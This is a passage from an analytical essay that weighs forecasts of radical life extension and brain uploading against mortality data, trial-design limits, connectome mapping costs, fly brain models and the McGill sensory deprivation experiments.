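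Under the Gompertz law, the risk of death doubles about every eight years of age, so the same threshold can be stated as a yearly fall in death rates. A man who turns 61 next year must face the risk that a man of 60 faces now, and the same must hold at every later age. Death rates at every age would therefore have to fall by 1 − 2^(−1/8), or about 8 per cent, each year. In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) put the figure at about 10 per cent, on the grounds that death rates at neighbouring ages differ by about that much.

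The goal seems less hopeless when divided into yearly steps. Nobody knows how to cut the risk of death 256-fold at once, but a fall of 8 per cent a year for 64 years would have about the same effect, and a person of 60 would need only the early reductions to live long enough to benefit from the later ones. De Grey argued that researchers who promise a modest gain of perhaps 30 per cent underrate what would follow from it. He agreed with the bioethicist Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension, that modest success in science often leads to advances far beyond what anyone expected. But modest success often doesn't lead to such advances, and the easiest repairs might come first, leaving damage that is progressively harder to treat.

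### The slowdown since 1990

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, Olshansky and three colleagues compared this kind of hope with death rates and life expectancies from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). They counted life extension as "radical" if life expectancy rose by about 0.3 years per calendar year, the pace of much of the twentieth century, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site lifespan.io.

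The rise in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere. South Korea and Hong Kong did better, which the researchers attribute to a late start, according to Scientific American, since both places made most of their gains in the past 25 years. In the United States the rise had nearly stopped even before the COVID-19 pandemic. Across the eight countries and Hong Kong, life expectancy rose by an average of 6.5 years over the whole period, according to figures in 24tv.ua, or 0.22 years (less than three months) per year. Under the Gompertz law, death rates that fall by 2 per cent a year raise life expectancy by almost exactly this much, and escape velocity would require them to fall about four times as fast.

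The researchers also estimated that, on average across the ten populations, 5.1 per cent of women and 1.8 per cent of men born in 2019 will reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8 and 4.4 per cent, and the United States had 3.1 and 1.3 per cent. According to the German sports-medicine magazine sportärztezeitung, they think survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men. They also calculated how long Japanese women would live if the radical pace had continued. About one in five would live past 120 and 6 per cent would reach 150, a result Olshansky hoped readers would find ridiculous.

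Each further year of life expectancy also seems to require a larger fall in deaths than the last. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a fall of 20.3 per cent in deaths from all causes, and raising men's from 82 to 83 a fall of 9.5 per cent. The simple Gompertz calculation gives about 8 per cent for every extra year. That is fairly close to the figure for men but far below the one for women, so the table above may overstate the gains for populations that already live long. Reaching a life expectancy of 110 would require eliminating most major causes of death.

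Some of the remaining gap could be closed without new science. In 2014 the richest 1 per cent of American men lived almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent, and for women the gap was 10 years. The ageing researcher Matt Kaeberlein thinks that healthy habits and surroundings could add about two decades to the average lifespan if everyone had them. He still expects unmodified human populations to level off close to 100, with a few individuals reaching 120 or 130.

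The word "unmodified" matters because no drug that slowed ageing existed, so the data can't show what one would do. Blagosklonny raises this objection to every claim of a fixed limit based on human records. De Grey accepted the new figures but objected to the paper's title, which calls radical life extension implausible in this century. He said the researchers had shown only that it needs breakthroughs against ageing, and had given no reason to think breakthroughs implausible.

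The researchers partly agree, writing that the limits they found "are not brick walls for longevity" and that treatments aimed at the causes of ageing might move them. Their verdict of "implausible" applies unless science slows ageing substantially. The paper is therefore strong evidence against expecting a long life just because life expectancy has always risen, but weak evidence against expecting one from a new kind of treatment. Steven Austad, a biologist who bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born, said the paper didn't affect the bet. Both men had agreed from the start that Austad would need a breakthrough in the biology of ageing to win, probably by the middle of the century.

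### Dates for escape velocity

Kurzweil expects the breakthroughs much sooner. According to 24tv.ua, he says research already gives people back about four months for every year they live. This is more than the record since 1990 supports, and less than half of what a man of 60 would need. Kurzweil expects AI to close the gap by 2032, and The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* quotes his reasoning. He predicts that computers will generate millions of possible treatments for every medical problem and test them all, and that by 2030 they will run the human trials on "simulated humans".

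Kurzweil has also given other dates. In a 2006 essay in Scientific American, he expected medicine to add more than a year annually to remaining life expectancy within 15 years, or by 2021. An extract in Fortune puts escape velocity at around 2030 for "the most diligent and informed people". In remarks quoted by 24tv.ua, he says people will get back a full year by 2029. The predicted wait has shortened from 15 years in 2006 to six years in 2026, but medicine had not achieved such gains by 2021, the only one of these dates to have arrived.

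De Grey puts the odds of a first version of escape velocity by the mid-2030s at roughly even, according to Futurist Speaker. He makes this estimate conditional on treatments that can rejuvenate the body by about twenty years. In his account, if doctors restored a 60-year-old woman to the state of a 40-year-old, she would have about two decades before she was back where she started. Researchers would have to find ways to repair whatever the first treatments had missed in that time.

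Andrew Steele, a scientist who writes about ageing, makes a similar case in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (2026) for people now in middle age or younger, but names no year. He argues that one advance could keep people alive long enough to benefit from the next. Freethink's *The End of Death as We Know It?* quotes him as saying that the first longevity medicines might win approval within five years "if we get serious about the science". Newsbomb's *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο* points out that 50 is not a scientific dividing line. The figure is more useful as a reminder that a person of 40 has some four decades left in which medicine could advance, while Kurzweil, who is 78, has far fewer.

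Olshansky told Popular Mechanics in November 2026 that escape velocity is voodoo demography, 24tv.ua reports. He supports research on slowing ageing, which he thinks could delay the diseases of old age and keep people healthy for longer. But he doubts that the gains could keep coming at the pace escape velocity requires, or that anyone could know by 2032 that they had.

### A century of biology in ten years

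In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He bases this on the view that more than half of such progress comes from a very small number of discoveries, about one a year, most of them tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing, better microscopes and the mRNA method of making vaccines. He guesses that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The AI he has in mind would act as those researchers, running in millions of copies and outdoing Nobel Prize winners in most fields. It would design and direct laboratory experiments as well as analyse their results.

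He gives several reasons for thinking that a shortage of talent limits biology. A few people make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill rather than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects often began as cheap side projects. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

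CRISPR looks obvious now partly because of hindsight. Nobody knows how many equally promising leads from the 1980s went nowhere, and pursuing them would have used up many clever researchers' time. Still, 25 years is a long delay, and an AI that had read the whole literature would be well placed to notice leads like CRISPR.

Amodei also lists what intelligence cannot hurry, and he applies the list to his own prediction:

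- Cells and animals live at a fixed speed. A culture may take days to grow, an animal experiment takes months, and a study of people can take decades.
- Data may be missing. Biologists have a great many measurements but few that isolate one effect from thousands of others.
- Living things are so complex that it is hard to predict what a change to one part will do to the rest.
- Human rules and habits slow things down, including the law on clinical trials.
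- The laws of physics set limits that nobody can get round.

He considers the first three the most serious in biology and says they are connected. Human rules matter later, when a treatment reaches patients.

The effect of these limits depends on whether experiments can run side by side. If a treatment needs four two-year rounds of testing, each building on the last, it will take eight years even if AI does all the thinking between rounds instantly. More researchers can develop a thousand treatments in those eight years, but they can't finish any one of them sooner. Ord's minimum generation time limits AI research in the same way, though its rounds last months rather than years. This is why Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

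Amodei expects the limits to loosen over time. AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes a live animal, or build simulations that better predict how a drug will act in people. Kurzweil's simulated humans are the extreme version of this hope. But a simulation of ageing is only as good as the biological data behind it, and the missing data and complexity that Amodei describes make one hard to build. Somebody would also have to check its predictions against real people before anyone should rely on them.

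Even if Amodei is right about the tenfold speed-up, lives would not necessarily double in length. Fifty to 100 years of progress would add 11 to 22 years to life expectancy at the pace of 1990 to 2019, or 15 to 30 years at the faster twentieth-century pace. Fitting that progress into a decade would bring the same gain sooner. Amodei's figure of 150 assumes that life expectancy will double again, as it did in the last century, but that doubling added 35 years and the next would have to add 75. If the gain came from lowering the risk of death at every age, the Gompertz law implies that the risk would have to fall more than 600-fold.

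So the doubling depends on slowing or reversing ageing, and Amodei accepts that this would take different methods from those that stopped children dying of infections. His evidence that this is possible comes from animals. Some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent with few ill effects, and some turtles live for 200 years. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* adds that silencing a single gene nearly doubles the lifespan of a worm. These cases show that lifespan is not fixed in animals generally, but they are weaker evidence about people, who already live much longer than most mammals of their size and may have some of the protection that such drugs give a rat. Amodei says only that people might reach escape velocity after a doubling, with no guarantee that biology allows it.

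### How to prove twenty extra years

Olshansky's demanding standard of proof would require researchers to count deaths from every cause, because a person whom a drug saves from a heart attack may die of cancer instead. They would also have to compare people who take the drug with similar people who don't. If the drug promises twenty more years, they would have to show that people lived those twenty years. Confirming treatments that appeared by 2029 might therefore take decades. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years and not yet know it.

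He replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a very large study to tell such a small benefit from chance. When a treatment works well, the trial can be short. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. In the diabetes trial that Newsbomb describes, 10 of the 12 patients who received a full dose of a stem-cell treatment no longer needed insulin a year later, an effect clear enough to detect without a large study.

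Whether this would help with ageing depends on what the drug does. Among 1,000 untreated men of 60, just under 40 will die within three years. If a drug immediately gave another 1,000 men of 60 the death risk of 40-year-olds, only about 7 of them would die in that time, and the benefit would be clear. If the drug instead halved the speed of ageing from then on, the treated men would age by two and a half years over the next five, and about 63 of them would die, compared with about 70 in the untreated group. Chance could easily produce a difference of seven, yet this drug would add more than eight years to a typical man's life. Amodei's reply therefore works for treatments that reverse ageing, but much less well for those that only slow it.

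Even a dramatic result would leave doubt, because the drug might stop working after five years or cause tumours after ten. Trials could quickly show that a COVID-19 vaccine worked because unprotected people catch the virus within weeks, but the benefit of a longevity drug is supposed to come late in life.

These delays weaken some forecasts more than others. By 2032 there could be at most a set of promising treatments, so escape velocity might have begun, but nobody could know. Proof in the 2050s would still come in time for someone who is 40 now, but someone who is 80 now would have to take the treatments before they were proven and bear the risk.

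A faster test would solve much of the problem. Amodei thinks the most important thing missing may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which researchers could measure in a blood sample after a few months instead of counting deaths for decades. Several candidates exist, including ageing clocks, which estimate a body's biological age, for example from chemical marks on its DNA.

Newsbomb describes how measures of biological age performed in CALERIE, a trial that randomly assigned people either to eat less for two years or to eat as usual. In a 2023 analysis, one DNA-based clock showed ageing slowed by about 2 to 3 per cent in the people who ate less, while two other measures showed no significant improvement. If the DNA-based clock is right and the effect lasted through 50 years of dieting, a person would be spared 12 to 18 months of ageing, but if the other two measures are right, there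 might be no benefit. The researchers did not conclude that anyone would live longer.

Amodei adds that the marker must be one that nobody can game. Grey hair is a fair marker of age, but dyeing it does not make anyone younger. Similarly, an AI system that searched millions of molecules for the one with the best effect on a clock might find one that changes the clock without slowing aging. Ruling this out requires checking that people whose clocks a drug has slowed live longer, which takes the decades the marker was supposed to save. Studies in short-lived animals can provide some evidence sooner, and a large treatment effect would help. The first drugs would have to be tested without a confirmed marker, but after a few long trials had confirmed one, trials of later drugs could rely on it with more confidence, at least if those drugs worked in a similar way.

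### Results in people

No trial has yet shown that a drug makes healthy people live longer. Researchers are studying metformin, a diabetes drug, and rapamycin, which doctors use to suppress the immune system, for possible effects on ageing, but with both drugs, a benefit in animals may not carry over to people.

Some drugs discovered with AI have reached patients, but they are aimed at particular diseases. The best-known is rentosertib, which is being tested for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the enzyme the drug targets and to design the molecule that blocks it. In a trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly measured side effects, but it also measured how much air patients could breathe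 out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest single dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than twenty patients, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Better breathing over 12 weeks in people with a lung disease also doesn't show that the drug slows aging.

Partial cell reprogramming targets ageing more directly. Four genes known as the Yamanaka factors can return an adult cell to a state like that of an early embryonic cell. A fully reprogrammed skin cell would no longer work as skin, so researchers try to stop partway, where the cell keeps its identity but behaves as if it were younger. David Sinclair, a biologist at Harvard, has used this method to restore sight in mice with damaged optic nerves. Life Biosciences, which he co-founded, uses three of the four genes and leaves out c-Myc, which can promote cancer.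 A virus carries the three genes into the eye, according to The News International.

The first human trial began in 2026. In April, a doctor injected the treatment, ER-100, into the eye of a man with advanced glaucoma, according to *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (Max, 2026). The trial mainly tests safety in people with glaucoma or NAION, a kind of stroke of the optic nerve, but it also examines whether damaged nerve cells recover some of their function. Another company, NewLimit, has announced a prototype drug that makes some human cells work as they did when they were younger, though this result is in cells, not patients.

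The eye is a sensible place to begin testing reprogramming because it is small and largely closed off, and a patient who loses sight in one eye still has the other. Success there would be the first sign that reprogramming can repair an ageing human tissue. A longer life would require similar repairs to the heart, blood vessels, immune system and brain, without causing cancer. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks and her co-authors argue that the parts of the body depend on one another so closely that inhibiting ageing without serious side effects would be exceedingly difficult.

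## What moving a mind into a machine would require

Uploading would free a mind from an ageing heart and immune system, but nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons.

### Emulation and simulation

A computer can imitate a person without copying anything inside that person's head. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain from the same inputs, by any means. An emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal chains of cause and effect, down to a chosen level of biological detail.

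In their example, a language model trained on one person's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain whatever trace the event had left, so it could recall the event or report that the memory was gone. A longer diary would help only a little, because it would still hold far less information than a brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

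The difference between a simulation and an emulation shows most in untested situations. A weather simulation can be right about tomorrow but wrong about next month because it models the atmosphere only coarsely. An emulator of an old games console reproduces the logic of the processor and memory, so a game behaves on a laptop as it would on the console. Both comparisons come from *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 critique of a claim about fruit flies. Uploads would face untested situations, since their input might be unlike anything a human has received. Even if a simulation passed for a person on its first day, it would be a poor guide to how that person would cope in those situations.

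### Recording a living brain

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second, and pass the signals on at junctions called synapses. To emulate a brain, researchers would record the activity of its neurons, map the wiring between them, build a computer model, and adjust the model's settings until its activity matches the recordings. The map shows which neurons can affect which others, and the recordings help show how strongly and how fast.

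Scientists record single neurons in two main ways. The first uses electrodes, which time every spike precisely but usually pick up only about a thousand neurons and damage the tissue they pass through. The second is to engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film them through a microscope. This method has captured about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike, and light does not reach far into a brain.

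No method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The following summary from Zanichelli and colleagues describes the field as of 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Best recordings | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half the neurons, for minutes at a time | About ten complete maps | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
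| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | Single circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes steady |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, but too blurred to tell all the cells apart | Complete | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | About a million neurons | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
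| Human | 86 billion | Tiny areas, in hospital patients | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | The full number of neurons, with guessed wiring |

Even a small brain can be hard to record. A worm bends so much as it crawls that software loses track of its neurons. A zebrafish larva is transparent, and it can lie still under a microscope for hours because it breathes through its skin. In one larva, a team recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons 200 times a second, which is fast enough to detect spikes, but the recording covered only a quarter to a third of the brain.

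For the human brain, *Building Brains on a Computer*, by the report's project lead, Schons, uses a target of 200 readings a second from every neuron, or 17.2 trillion a second in total. Filming a million mouse neurons 20 times a second yields 20 million readings a second, about 860,000 times too few. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, estimates that data-gathering capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the gap would take more than 80 years, and the physical limits on light and electrodes may make it impossible.

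Researchers therefore hope to avoid recording the activity of most of a human brain. In fish, flies and worms they can measure both structure and activity, and perhaps learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. They would then apply the same rules to a map of a human brain. In a first attempt, now under way, a team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded some 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Human emulation depends heavily on this approach, but Zanichelli and colleagues call predicting function from structure an unsolved problem.

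### Mapping the wiring

A complete map of a brain's wiring is called a connectome. To make one, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The process destroys the brain, which is one reason philosophers disagree about whether an uploaded person would have survived.

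The first connectome, of a worm, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work and cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of flies and fish larvae have cost about $100 per neuron. Mammalian neurons cost more to map because they are larger and branch more. Proofreading one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more and cost about $1,000. At that price, proofreading a map of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost about $86 trillion.

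| Price per neuron | Where the price comes from | Cost of a human map |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm connectome | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone, for rodents today | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent maps of small animals | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for about 2030 | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Schons's target for a billion-dollar project | $0.9 billion |

The price took almost 40 years to fall 165-fold, and it must fall another 10,000-fold from $100 to reach the last line. But it has recently been falling faster, mostly because of AI. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would need $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognize what a real one looks like. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading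 about 80-fold, which would lower Wellcome's proofreading estimate to $90–260 million.

Microscopy is getting cheaper too. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the one in nappies and swell it to up to twenty times its normal size. An ordinary light microscope can then show the synapses. Dyes can also mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so software can tell neighbouring cells apart.

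Schons expects that, with proofreading largely automated, a first mouse connectome will cost a few hundred million dollars and a first human one about a hundred billion. He gets the human figure simply by multiplying by a thousand. The images of a human brain alone would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression. So far, the largest human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully proofread 104.

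### Which details matter

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that even a perfect one does not give the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the cells' electrical properties. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also contribute to its computations, as may hormones and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). An emulation might even need the states of individual molecules. Nobody knows how much of this detail is necessary, and each addition makes the scan more expensive.

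Experiments on worms suggest that a map of the wiring is not enough to predict how signals travel between neurons. One group used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often failed to follow the routes that the connectome predicted, because neurons also release substances that act on cells they do not touch. These substances include over 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that included them. However, worms rely on this kind of signalling more than most animals do, so the result may exaggerate the problem for people.

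An emulation may also be able to leave out many details. Amodei, who once worked in neuroscience, suspects that the details of how single neurons communicate won't matter for most interesting questions about what brain circuits compute. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and that brains should be at least as tolerant because they evolved in noisy conditions. Another replied that random errors tend to cancel out, whereas leaving out a signalling pathway causes the same error everywhere. A minute dose of LSD, for example, alters signalling without changing the wiring, and it greatly changes a person's experience.

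The second reader's argument is stronger, at least when the aim is to copy a particular person. Tolerance to damage might keep an emulation coherent, but its moods, tastes and judgement could still drift away from the original person's.

Plasticity may be the hardest thing to copy. A scan shows the synapses as they were when the brain was preserved, but it does not directly show the rules by which they would have changed. An emulation with frozen connections might talk sensibly for a few minutes and then prove unable to form a lasting memory. It could not adjust to new input of any kind. If it broke down, that would be evidence of bad copying, not evidence that human minds cannot adapt.

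### What the fly models have shown

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a very simple model of the whole fly brain. Every neuron followed the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total crossed a threshold. The strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. So for simple reflexes, the wiring carries much of the information. Most of the model brain stayed silent during the test, and the model could not learn.

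In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating, next to a display of its brain activity. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual body that other researchers had built.

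The brain model and the virtual body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the model calculates how the rest of the brain responds. A program then translates the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body into an instruction to walk, turn, groom or feed. Real flies have more than 1,000 such command neurons, but Eon Systems used only a few and set their effects on the body manually. The leg movements came from a controller already trained to imitate walking flies, and the visual activity on the display had little effect on the fly's behavior. Hormones, hunger and learning were largely missing.

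Critics objected in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* that a short script would have produced nearly the same video by making the fly groom if there was dust, eat if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. The objection is serious because it means the fly's behaviour provides almost no evidence about the quality of the brain model. Andregg replied that there are different levels of uploading. The critics answered that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload two years earlier. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises the company, said he had told it not to announce an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed standards of success.

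A second wave of demonstrations came in September 2026, after Janelia released the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's fly had lacked. Enthusiasts posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault examined the ones whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single track and made little use of its vision. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced most of the performance. The new connectome could still be valuable because it should let researchers replace Eon's ready-made walking controller with the fly's own circuits.

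Mouse models are less complete. One from the Allen Institute in Seattle covers 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, about 0.3 per cent of the brain's total. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated a human brain with 86 billion neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of normal speed, because the processors spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. The work showed that computers can simulate roughly as many neurons as a human brain has, but it did not reproduce the wiring of any actual person's brain.

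### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a fish larva within three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the end of the century. His budget for the human emulation also seems to assume that mapping the brain will cost less than the hundred billion dollars he estimates at current equipment prices.

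The Allen Institute also estimates three to eight years for fish and flies and a few decades for humans, but one of its scientists helped write the 2025 report, so this is not independent support. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Nobody has mapped even one per cent of a mouse brain at the level of synapses, so that date is hard to take seriously for anything that meets the definition of an emulation. Rahnev, at the other extreme, expects a wait of more than a century.

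AI could bring the date forward, as it already has by helping with proofreading, and it could also help to fit the models and work out how neurons behave from their structure. Schons doubts that these gains will speed up the work dramatically, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue and can go no faster than the chemistry allows. As in drug research, more equipment cannot shorten successive rounds of trial and error. If an emulated mouse behaves strangely because the scan missed an important molecule, researchers have to stain and scan another mouse, perhaps many times before they risk a human brain.

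Amodei reaches a similar view from a more optimistic starting point. He extends his forecast for biology to neuroscience and calls uploading "almost certainly possible in principle", but he thinks technical and social obstacles will probably delay it beyond the five to ten years his forecast covers. So even someone who accepts his forecast for medicine should expect longer lives well before uploads.

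All of Schons's dates are for a generic brain, which researchers would assemble from data on many individuals and which would have nobody's memories. Even simple animals differ considerably from one another. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. Uploading a particular person would require copying that person's own synapses and whatever else turns out to store memory and character. Schons regards this as a further and more speculative step.

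On his central forecast, someone who is 40 now would be in their early sixties when the first generic emulation ran, and between about 80 and 110 if it came 20 to 50 years late. They might not have to live that long, because mapping starts with a dead, chemically fixed brain, and a well-preserved one could in principle be stored for decades until microscopes improve. This would work only if the chemicals had kept the details that matter, and nobody can be sure of that until someone finds out which details those are.

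## A mind with too little input

The simplest way to run an upload without a body would be to keep every sensory neuron permanently silent. Rougier considers this in his essay for The Conversation and rejects it because of the sensory deprivation experiments that the psychologist Donald Hebb directed at McGill University in the early 1950s. According to Rougier, most of the student participants quit after two or three days because of confused thoughts and hallucinations.

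*Sensory Deprivation*, a review in a psychiatric journal, similarly concludes from experiments and the experiences of explorers and prisoners that people stay mentally stable only if they can perceive enough of the world around them. If so, a bodiless upload would presumably do worse than a student in a cubicle, because it would have lost far more of its contact with the world.

### The McGill cubicle

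Hebb's project grew out of fears about brainwashing. Western governments wanted to know how communist interrogators got prisoners to make false confessions, and at a meeting in Montreal in June 1951 Hebb suggested that isolation might partly explain it. Canada's Defence Research Board then paid for the work, according to Oosenbrug (2020) in *Building a “Cross-Roads Discipline” at McGill University*. Rougier writes that the CIA financed it. According to Canada's History, the grant was Canadian, but CIA officials attended the meeting and the agency later received copies of the results.

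Each student earned $20 a day for lying on a bed in a small cubicle. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes. Gloves and long cardboard cuffs kept him from feeling objects with his hands, and a U-shaped pillow and the hum of an air conditioner masked other sounds. Hebb had hoped to observe people for up to six weeks, but most left within a few days and nobody stayed longer than a week.

After the first day the students found it harder and harder to solve problems in their heads. By the second day they could barely organise their thoughts, and some complained that they could no longer even daydream. Complex hallucinations began on about the third day. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* describes a student who saw a gigantic set of false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and another who felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm. The visions stopped when the students left the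 cubicle, but headaches and clumsy handwriting sometimes lasted another 24 hours.

A doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, Doane's *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (1955), gives more exact figures. Doane reexamined the records of 29 students whom his colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott had isolated earlier. Four were confident that they had not hallucinated. Seven could not say when their hallucinations occurred, or whether they had been awake. For the other 18, the first hallucination came after 33 hours on average, with a range of 9 to 85 hours.

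Those 18 students stayed for an average of 75 hours, so they typically remained for about 42 hours after the hallucinations began, which does not fit well with the idea that hallucinations drove people out. Most of the visions were also less dramatic than the false teeth. In Doane's own experiment, 9 of 13 students hallucinated. They usually saw patches of light or wallpaper-like patterns before any objects or scenes, and at first only with their eyes closed. They had little control over what they saw. When an experimenter asked one student to see a bottle of beer, he saw an empty bottle upside down.

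### Fog and darkness

The students had plenty of light and sound, but neither had any pattern. Doane tested whether this mattered by keeping two of his 13 subjects in total darkness until near the end. Both reported hallucinations almost immediately after he replaced their opaque masks with translucent ones. Five students were hallucinating persistently in diffuse light when he put them in the dark. Their visions became more vivid for a few minutes and then faded. In three students they disappeared within two hours, and in the other two they became much weaker.

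Having silent sensory neurons would be more like being in darkness than in fog. The McGill hallucinations are therefore weaker evidence about Rougier's silent upload than they first appear, although seven people are too few to be sure. The decline in thinking is harder to dismiss, because some later experiments in darkness and silence also found it.

### What the students expected

A volunteer who has to sign a forbidding release form and then notices a panic button has good reason to expect something unpleasant. Orne and Scheibe (1964) suspected that such cues caused part of the effect, so they designed an experiment that kept the cues and left out the deprivation.

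Twenty male students each spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with a desk, two comfortable chairs, a sandwich and a flask of iced water. They could walk about and hear cars, birds and voices. Ten of them met an experimenter who wore a white coat, asked about dizziness and fainting, and left a tray of drugs labelled "Emergency Tray" in view. These students signed a release form and learned how to use a red alarm button. The other ten met an experimenter in business clothes, who told them they were the control group for a study of sensory deprivation.

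All the students took a set of tests that had shown effects in earlier deprivation research. On 13 of 14 scores, the group that expected trouble differed from the controls in the direction expected from those studies. Only six of the differences were statistically significant, by a lenient standard, but a pattern this consistent would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Students who expected trouble said that the walls were wavering or that objects on the desk were coming to life. Some could not concentrate for more than a few seconds, and one pressed the alarm. Most of the controls sat quietly and did sums, although one became upset and left three minutes before the end.

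Orne and Scheibe point out that they did not restrict input, so we can't tell from their data what restricting it does. The symptoms were also fairly mild, and the experimenter who rated them knew which group each student was in. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to take the McGill reports at face value. Doane had told his subjects to report any "visual images" that appeared, which must have led them to expect some.

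Expectation cannot easily explain everything. When Doane's students took off their masks and looked at two parallel black lines, eight of the 13 saw them bow outwards and three saw them bow inwards. For three students, the direction of the curve reversed when he turned the card on its side. Students seem unlikely to have guessed that they should report this effect. Doctors had also seen similar problems long before these experiments. In 1863 Sichel described at least seven patients who became delirious a few nights after cataract surgery, while bandages covered their eyes. All were over sixty, and their age or the operation might have contributed, but another doctor saw delirium in a patient he had only placed in a dark room before surgery. Loss of patterned input probably does cause hallucinations and distorted vision in many people, while expectation probably accounts for a good part of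 the distress.

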